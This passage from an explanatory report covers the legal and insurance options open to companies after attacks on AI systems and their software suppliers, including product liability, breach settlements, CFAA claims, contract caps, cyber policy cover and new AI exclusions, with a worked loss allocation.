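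Brennick could still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may restrict this defence. A court can order Brennick to disclose evidence, and if Brennick refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult.

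**Only people can claim under the directive**, not companies. Relatives may claim after a death, and an insurer that has paid a victim may take over the claim. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. The patient could claim for the reaction to penicillin, but the hospital could not claim for lost income. The directive does not cover a stolen identity or a $300 payment to a fraudster, so it would have done little to help Mercor's contractors.

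### Product liability for software in the US

US product liability comes mainly from state law, and courts have often treated software as a service or as information rather than a product. That is changing for AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies over her son's death to proceed, and treated the company's chatbot app as a product for claims about its design. Other courts may disagree, especially when a claim is about what a program said.

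| Question | EU directive | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Yes, including cloud software | Depends on the state and the type of claim |
| Can poor security be a defect? | Yes, if it makes the product unsafe | Possibly, usually as a design defect |
| Does an attacker's act excuse the manufacturer? | No, if a defect also contributed | It may, especially if nobody could foresee the attack |
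| Who can sue? | People, but not companies | People, and companies in some cases |
| Can someone claim for money loss alone? | No | Usually not |

US courts rarely allow claims over a flaw that nobody has exploited. In *Cahen v. Toyota*, drivers argued that their cars were worth less because hackers could take control of them. The courts dismissed the case because nobody had hacked the drivers' cars and the loss in value was speculative. The owner of an AI model with a newly discovered backdoor would probably meet the same objection until the backdoor caused some harm.

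### How much do settlements pay?

Most data breach suits that survive early challenges settle, usually without any admission of fault. The biggest cases in a Cornerstone Research survey of settlements from 2018 to 2021 settled for $1 to $5 per class member, according to a repost of a Business Insider article at corrmag.pages.dev. ComplianceHub.Wiki calls this range "typical", which is misleading because the biggest cases also have the most people sharing the money. T-Mobile's $350 million settlement in 2022 came to less than $5 for each of about 76 million people.

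Smaller groups often get more per person. The law firm Orrick agreed in 2024 to pay $8 million over a breach affecting about 638,000 people, or roughly $12.50 each. At $1 to $5 each, the 40,000 people in Gill's complaint would get $40,000 to $200,000 in total, which is almost certainly too low an estimate for Mercor if the intruder took Social Security numbers and identity documents.

Individual payments can look generous because few people file a claim. *TRC Staffing Data Breach Settlement* (Levine, 2026) describes a $1.7 million fund, announced in September, that offers each claimant up to $200, or up to $5,000 for documented losses. Even if no money went to lawyers' fees or larger claims, the fund could pay $200 to only 8,500 people, and each person would get less if more applied.

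A class settlement does not end a case until a judge approves it. In September 2026 a California judge declined to give preliminary approval to a $2.3 million settlement over an attack on OE Federal Credit Union. Law360's *OE Fed Credit Union's $2.3M 'Boilerplate' Breach Deal Denied* reports that the lawyers had not supplied enough information to show whether the deal was good for customers.

### Records that help a defendant

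A defendant needs records made at the time, because a policy written after the attack shows little about the care it took before.

| What the company may need to prove | Useful records |
|---|---|
| It handled updates sensibly | Lock files, and a dated policy explaining how long it waits and why |
| It checked its suppliers | The full audit report behind a certificate, and notes of who read it |
| It reacted quickly | Times of the first warning and of each key's cancellation, with a test showing the key no longer worked |
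| The intruder did not take a particular person's data | Storage access logs and a list of the copied files |
| The claimant agreed to arbitrate | The signed contract, or a dated copy of the sign-up page |
| What the model told a patient | The saved reply, the model's checksum and the name of anyone who approved it |

The storage logs may save Larkfield the most money. If it can show that the intruder copied 9,000 patients' messages and not the whole archive, the other patients have little basis for a claim. Without logs, it may have to notify every patient and negotiate with a much larger group.

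Once Larkfield expects a lawsuit, it has to stop deleting relevant records, including through automatic clean-up. A US court can penalise a company that loses electronic evidence it should have kept. In severe cases of deliberate destruction, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company.

The team should also assume that the other side will read its investigation report. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a report that the security company Mandiant had written about its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had supervised the work. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar services and had shared the report widely, so the court decided that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Larkfield should have its investigators distinguish what they know from what they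 suspect, and keep legal advice in a separate document.

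## Recovering losses from attackers, suppliers and insurers

Brennick can also try to recover its own losses from the attacker, its suppliers and its insurer. The attacker is the most to blame but the least likely to pay, and a supplier's contract usually limits what it owes. A cyber insurance policy, if Brennick has one, is normally worth more than both. Brennick should call its insurer on the first day, because most policies require prompt notice and many cover investigators' fees only if the insurer has approved the investigators.

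### Suing the attacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal law, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it also lets victims sue. Brennick would have to show that a violation caused it damage or loss, and that at least one of several aggravating factors was present, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Damage has the same meaning as in a criminal case, so it includes encrypting or altering a model. Loss is defined separately. *§ 7.06 Civil Liability Under the CFAA*, a chapter of a legal treatise, quotes the definition as "any reasonable cost to any victim", including the cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring the data to its earlier condition. Lost revenue counts only if it results from an interruption of service.

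Most victims can easily reach $5,000, since a few days of an outside investigator's time costs more than that. But they can count only losses from their own incident. Under the wording of *18 USC 1030*, only the government can add losses from related attacks on other computers. A clinic like Larkfield may not need to reach $5,000, because actual or potential interference with a patient's medical care is another of the factors. The deadline to sue is two years from the attack or from the discovery of the damage.

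Two older claims come from state law. **Trespass to chattels** means interfering with someone's movable property. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that a former employee's mass emails to Intel staff were not a trespass, because they neither damaged Intel's computers nor stopped them working properly. **Conversion** means taking or destroying someone's property as if it were one's own. A federal appeals court accepted in 2003 that an internet domain name could be converted, and New York's highest court accepted the same for electronic records in 2007.

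No court seems to have decided whether a model's weights can be the subject of either claim. The table gives the likely position.

| What the attacker did | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Trespass or conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted the model | Strong: covers restoring the model and income lost in the outage | Strong, if the court treats weights as property |
| Altered the weights | Strong: covers checking and repairing the model | Fairly strong, because the original file is gone |
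| Copied the model | Covers the investigation, but probably not the lost advantage | Weak, because the owner still has the model |
| Ran up an AI bill with a stolen key | Uncertain, because nothing was damaged or interrupted | Weak against a thief who used only the provider's computers |
| Mined cryptocurrency on the victim's GPUs | Covers the clean-up | Fairly strong, if the mining slowed the machines |

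A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for a copied model is weak, partly because the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. Trade secret law suits a copied model better. It allows a court to award the thief's gains or a reasonable licence fee, provided the owner took sensible steps to keep the model secret.

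Victims cannot recover losses from an attacker nobody can identify, such as the October attacker at LiteLLM. Even an arrest may not recover much. In the TeamPCP case, the criminal proceeds named in the charges are tiny compared with the police estimate of repair costs. A US criminal court can order an offender to repay victims without their having to sue. However, the Supreme Court held in 2018 that the main federal restitution law does not generally cover the cost of a company's private investigation.

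### ByteDance's suit against a former intern

An insider is easier to find than an outside attacker. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sued a former doctoral intern in Beijing in 2024, accusing him of sabotaging the training of an AI model. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. According to the company, he tampered with the project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were shared out. ByteDance dismissed him that August. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) notes that companies in China often sue employees but rarely sue interns or seek this much.

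ByteDance's public statements may have made its case harder. It said the tampering had affected a research project but no official projects or other business. It also called online reports of 8,000 affected GPUs and millions of dollars in losses exaggerated, according to TechNode. Those statements would reassure customers, but a defence lawyer could quote them to argue that the loss was well below 8 million yuan. ByteDance could best counter that argument with logs of the ruined training runs, the price of the GPU time and the hours staff spent looking for the fault.

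Nobody seems to have reported a judgment or settlement by early December 2026, so the accusation remains unproven. Even if ByteDance wins the full amount, it may struggle to collect it from a former intern.

### The economic loss rule

A supplier usually has a known address and more money than an individual attacker, such as a rogue intern. However, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not allow victims to sue under it for negligently designed software. That leaves claims for breach of contract or negligence, and the economic loss rule restricts negligence claims by companies that have lost only money.

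The leading California case, *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank*, concerned home loans rather than computers. Kwang Sheen fell behind on two loans secured on his house and asked Wells Fargo to change their terms. He said that the bank never answered properly and that its letters led him to think his home was safe. A later owner of one of the loans foreclosed. Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye (2022) held that Sheen could not sue the bank for handling his request carelessly, because his loss was purely financial and arose from his contract with the bank. People use contracts to settle in advance who bears which risk, and a negligence claim would let one side reopen the bargain.

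By the same reasoning, if the supplier of a paid AI gateway carelessly ships malware in an update, Brennick's contract with the supplier determines whether it can recover its lost income. Even without a contract, a business may be unable to recover such losses. Cantil-Sakauye refers to an earlier case in which a huge gas leak drove customers away from local businesses. Those businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company, although they had never agreed to bear that risk. A company that lost income because of malware in a free package could be in a similar position.

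Two years later the court explained the exceptions. Michael Rattagan, a lawyer in Buenos Aires and the registered legal representative of two Uber subsidiaries, alleged that Uber hid its plan to launch there without the city's approval. Police raided his office after the launch, and prosecutors later charged him with offences including tax evasion. Justice Corrigan (2024), in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, wrote that a party to a contract can sue for fraudulent concealment if the duty to be honest exists independently of the contract and the deception exposes the claimant to a risk that neither side reasonably had in mind when they signed.

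A gateway supplier that knew its publishing key had leaked and hid this from customers might face such a claim. Forgetting to revoke a key already listed for revocation, as happened at LiteLLM, is carelessness rather than concealment. Corrigan also mentions an exception for special relationships, such as those between lawyer and client or insurer and policyholder, but software suppliers rarely have that kind of relationship with a customer.

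The exception for property damage is more promising after a ransomware attack, but it does not cover damage to the faulty product itself. In the 1965 case that began California's rule, the buyer of a defective truck could recover his lost profits under the manufacturer's warranty, but not through a wider claim outside the contract. Similarly, the exception would not apply if a malicious update broke only the gateway. An update that encrypted Brennick's model would have damaged something else Brennick owned, if data counts as property.

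In February 2026, a Massachusetts judge accepted that losing data can count as property damage. Calvary Design Team had paid a ransom to get back data that an attacker had deleted, then sued its storage company, Wasabi, and a consultant, Winslow. In the ruling, quoted in Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026), the judge distinguished earlier data breach cases in which the owners still had their data. Calvary had lost all of its data, which the judge found "sufficiently tangible" to be property damage even though the loss was temporary.

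That reasoning applies well to an encrypted model but poorly to a copied one. Its application to altered weights is less clear, since the owner still has a working file, but not the one it trained. The decision also came from one trial judge at an early stage of the case, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. Calvary won this ruling, but its contract with Winslow excluded consequential damages for lost data, and the judge said this seriously restricts what Calvary can recover on its contract claim, and possibly on others.

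### CrowdStrike and Movate

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights. Delta sued CrowdStrike for about $500 million. The outage involved no malware, but it put customers in much the same legal position as a malicious update would.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, allowed part of Delta's suit against CrowdStrike to continue. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* emphasises the surviving claims: gross negligence, computer trespass and a narrowed fraud claim. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* describes the ruling as a defeat for Delta. Ellerbe applied the economic loss rule because the two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed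 to avoid it but did not.

Gross negligence is much worse than an ordinary mistake. Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, CrowdStrike says the claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", something courts seldom find between companies bargaining at arm's length. That reading serves CrowdStrike's interests, but the contract is a serious obstacle for Delta even if the reading is wrong. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the contract limits liability and excludes indirect damages, and that CrowdStrike expects to owe single-digit millions at most, which would be less than 2% of Delta's claim.

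In December 2024, an intruder breached PowerSchool, which sells software to schools, using login details stolen from an employee of its contractor Movate. The breach exposed data on nearly 50 million students and teachers. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reports that on 25 March 2026 Judge Roger Benitez let students and teachers continue suing Movate for negligence, negligent hiring and supervision, and breach of fiduciary duty. In a separate order, he found that one group of school districts had also adequately pleaded claims.

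The districts' claims are more relevant to Brennick than the students' claims, because the districts are organisations suing over a supplier's supplier. They are also suing PowerSchool itself. KTMC's *PowerSchool Holdings Inc*, a page by a law firm on the districts' side, reports that their contract claims against PowerSchool are going ahead and that the case is in discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame* (Grande, 2025) reports that another federal judge allowed negligence claims against both the maker of the file transfer tool MOVEit and companies that used it. None of these defendants has lost at trial, but the rulings show that a supplier may have to spend years defending itself, which gives it a reason to settle.

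### Licences and liability caps

Most free software comes with an "as is" clause. The MIT licence, which covers most of LiteLLM's code, gives no warranty and excludes the authors' liability for any claim connected with the software. The Apache 2.0 licence, common for open models, has similar terms but makes an exception where the law requires one, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

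A claimant could argue that these clauses do not cover malware, because the software's developers neither wrote nor released it. That argument would probably fail against an honest project whose password was stolen, because the MIT wording is broad. It might be stronger against a company that ignored a specific warning. California does not allow contracts to exclude liability for fraud or deliberate harm, and its highest court held in 2025 that a clause capping damages for deliberate harm is also invalid. Contracts can generally still limit liability for ordinary carelessness, which is the most that suppliers are responsible for in most supply-chain attacks.

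Paid contracts usually cap the supplier's liability at the fees for the previous year. If Brennick pays $60,000 a year for its gateway, that is the most it can expect to recover, however large its loss. Many contracts also exclude "consequential" losses, which can include lost profits and lost data. A supplier could argue that the cost of retraining a model is a consequential loss, while the buyer could argue that it is a repair cost.

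Brennick has to deal with this before it signs. It could ask for a higher cap for security failures and for wording that counts the cost of rebuilding a model as a direct loss. It should also tell the supplier what the model would cost to replace because, as Corrigan points out, contract damages are generally limited to losses the parties had in mind or could reasonably foresee. A gateway company may not know that its customer keeps a $400,000 model on the same network. A large supplier may refuse to change its terms for a small customer, but Brennick would then at least know how much insurance it needs.

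### Should maintainers, registries and model hubs pay?

Some of the most damaging attacks reach victims through suppliers who charged them nothing. The argument for holding these suppliers liable is that they are often best placed to prevent the harm. A maintainer can protect thousands of companies by replacing one publishing token, which none of those companies could replace themselves. Under Learned Hand's test, an hour's precaution is well worth taking when the possible loss runs to millions.

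If unpaid maintainers were liable for losses, they would have no earnings from the code to offset that risk and probably no insurance. Many would stop publishing, and attackers target abandoned projects. Maintainers also cannot control, or even know, whether someone uses a package for a hobby or to run a hospital. Companies that earn money from free code can pin its version, inspect it and insure against its failure.

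Registries and hubs are in a stronger position because they see every upload and can block any of them for everyone. They currently have a good deal of protection under US law, since Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users upload. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to reject claims against Apple over a fake cryptocurrency app in its App Store. EU law protects a host until it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly.

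A registry that had to pay for every malicious package would probably approve packages before publishing them. That would stop some attacks but also delay security fixes, and a non-profit such as the one behind PyPI might not be able to afford it. Hugging Face is a business, and its trending list helped advertise the fake Privacy Filter. Still, it would be unfair to hold the company responsible for a backdoor that no existing scanner can reliably find.

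It seems best to exempt volunteers and make commercial hosts and publishers liable for ignoring credible warnings. This rule would not have helped most LiteLLM victims, since PyPI acted within hours, but it might have made the company behind LiteLLM check that somebody had revoked the key on its list. Brennick cannot use the EU's new Product Liability Directive because it gives organisations no claim.

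### What a cyber policy covers

Cyber policies differ a great deal, so the table shows only the usual position.

| Part of the loss | Usual position | Common dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation, legal advice and notices | Covered | Whether the insurer approved the firms |
| Income lost in an outage | Covered after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours | When the outage should have ended |
| Restoring data | Covered | Whether retraining a model counts |
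| Stolen AI usage | Depends on the wording, often with a low limit | Whether a usage bill is a direct loss |
| Claims over stolen data | Covered | Whether the company described its security truthfully when it applied |
| Physical injury to other people | Usually excluded | Whether another policy covers it |
| Value of a copied model | Usually excluded | |
| Better systems than before | Usually excluded | What counts as an improvement |

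A company can lose its whole insurance policy if it gives false answers on the application. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a manufacturer that had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy as if it had never existed. Larkfield should have an engineer check the answers on its application before anyone signs it.

Some insurers now mention LLMjacking, the theft of AI computing, by name. Hinton (2026), in *Criminals Run AI On Stolen Keys. Some Insurers Now Cap The Bill*, relays a Financial Times report that QBE had introduced a separate limit for it, around $250,000 on a policy with $5 million of cover. A thief would use that up in about five and a half days at Sysdig's worst-case rate of about $46,000 a day, and in less than two and a half days at its rate for the most expensive models, which is above $100,000 a day. Coalition,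 another insurer, covers charges that criminals run up on a customer's cloud and internet services, though a lower limit may apply there too.

Hinton suggests asking whether the policy's fraud cover includes AI services, whether usage charges count as a direct loss, and what limit applies. The deductible, the amount of a loss that the customer must bear before the insurer pays, matters just as much. Brennick's earlier $12,000 bill would be below the deductible in many policies, and the insurer would then pay nothing even if the wording clearly covered the loss.

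The cost of retraining a model may be the largest item in dispute. Versions of Beazley's Breach Response policy cover the reasonable cost of replacing or restoring data. If neither is possible, they cover only the cost of finding that out. A policyholder would argue that weights are data and that retraining replaces them. The insurer could answer that nobody can restore weights without a backup, and that a newly trained model has different weights even if it does the same job. The policyholder's reading seems better where the policy says "replace", and the insurer's where it covers only "restoring" data from copies. No published court decision seems to address this question.

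A case involving Southwest Airlines gives policyholders some help. The airline claimed for vouchers, refunds and other costs after a computer failure in 2016, but its insurer, Liberty, argued that many of these resulted from voluntary business decisions. An appeals court ruled for Southwest in 2024 and sent the case back. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* reports that in January 2026 the lower court broadly interpreted cover for costs that "would not have been incurred but for" the interruption. Under similar wording, Brennick could argue that renting extra GPUs to finish sooner is covered, because it would not have rented them without the attack. Other policies define the loss more narrowly.

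Improvements made during repair, which insurers call betterment, complicate claims because the organisation often cannot rebuild exactly what it had. The old base model may no longer be available, or the old software may contain the flaw that let the attacker in. Some policies pay part of the cost of a safer replacement. Brennick should ask its contractors for two prices, one for matching the old model's quality and one for any improvement on it, and get the insurer's agreement before work starts.

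War exclusions became a concern after the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread to companies around the world in 2017. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts did not apply to an attack on a company outside any military action. The remaining insurers settled in 2024.

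Insurers later rewrote these exclusions. Since 2023, the Lloyd's market in London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. An attack by a criminal group like TeamPCP should not trigger that exclusion, and neither should a government spy copying one company's model. A state-backed attack through a software package that hospitals everywhere use might trigger it, but the insurer would normally have to prove that the exclusion applied. Policies differ on how much evidence is needed to blame a government.

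### The new AI exclusions

Ordinary business policies are changing faster than cyber policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes an optional exclusion, Form CG 40 47, that a major US drafter of standard insurance forms introduced in January 2026. The exclusion removes cover under a general liability policy for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which the form defines to include any trained system that can produce text, images or code.

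That could leave a gap in cover if an intruder altered Larkfield's model and a patient took a double dose. The cyber policy would probably exclude the physical injury. The general liability policy might once have covered it, but the new exclusion would give the insurer a strong reason to refuse. Larkfield would have to rely on its medical malpractice cover, if that extends to advice from software. The insurer AXA XL acknowledges in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) that losses from AI may not fit into one category of risk. The report lists a defective output that harms someone else as one of four scenarios, but doesn't specify which policy should pay.

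The phrase "arising out of" could also cause disputes over ordinary malware. If a credential stealer arrives in an AI gateway, an insurer might claim that the theft arose out of AI. The better view is that the stealer was a conventional program that happened to be delivered in an AI package. QBE has told the press that its main cover still applies when an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident, but that statement is not policy wording. Larkfield should ask for policy wording confirming that no AI exclusion applies to malware or unauthorised access.

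It is not clear how many claims have failed because of these exclusions. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, quotes Erin Kenneally as warning that insurers are removing cover for AI faster than they add it. Kenneally's company wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks. Assured, a London firm that arranges cyber insurance, knew of no insurer that had refused a cyber claim because AI was involved. Both have a commercial interest, and they may both be right, since an exclusion can be in thousands of policies before an insurer uses it to refuse a claim.

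### One loss of $600,000

Suppose a commercial gateway supplier sends Brennick an update containing malware. An intruder encrypts the model, which has no usable backup, and steals an AI key. Nobody identifies the intruder. Brennick's policy has a $1 million limit, a $50,000 deductible and a 12-hour waiting period. It treats retraining as restoring data and caps cover for stolen AI usage at $50,000, which is 5% of the policy limit, as in the QBE example.

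| Loss | Amount | Covered | Why the figures differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and new credentials | $90,000 | $90,000 | |
| Stolen AI usage | $60,000 | $50,000 | Limit for this loss |
| Retraining | $250,000 | $210,000 | Insurer treats $40,000 as improvement |
| 40-day interruption, at $5,000 a day | $200,000 | $197,500 | Waiting period |
| **Total** | **$600,000** | **$547,500** | |

After the deductible, the insurer pays $497,500, which leaves Brennick with $102,500 of its own losses. The supplier's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, $60,000. The supplier agrees to pay that amount, and Brennick spends $15,000 on lawyers to get it.

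An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the customer's rights against whoever caused the loss. Many US states let the customer recover its uninsured losses first, though the policy may change that order. We assume here that Brennick recovers its uninsured losses first, but it cannot collect for the same loss twice. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* describes an insurer refusing to pay United Airlines for the 2024 outage because, the insurer says, other companies have already compensated the airline in full.

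| Who bears the loss | Policy covers retraining | Policy excludes retraining | No cyber policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Supplier, after legal fees | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Insurer | $497,500 | $287,500 | $0 |
| Brennick | $57,500 | $267,500 | $555,000 |

The outcome in the middle column could be worse for Brennick. An insurer that refuses to pay for retraining may also argue that the interruption ended on the third day, when the servers were clean, and that the other 37 days were part of the retraining. On that basis it would pay only $102,500, and Brennick would bear $452,500. If the gateway had been a free package with an "as is" licence, Brennick would probably lose the supplier's $45,000 as well.

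In the incidents NetDiligence studied, insurers paid 32% of the total cost, far below the 83% in the first column. Before any attack, Brennick could improve its chances of recovering its losses by asking the insurer to confirm in writing that retraining a model counts as restoring data, and that the interruption lasts until the new model works.
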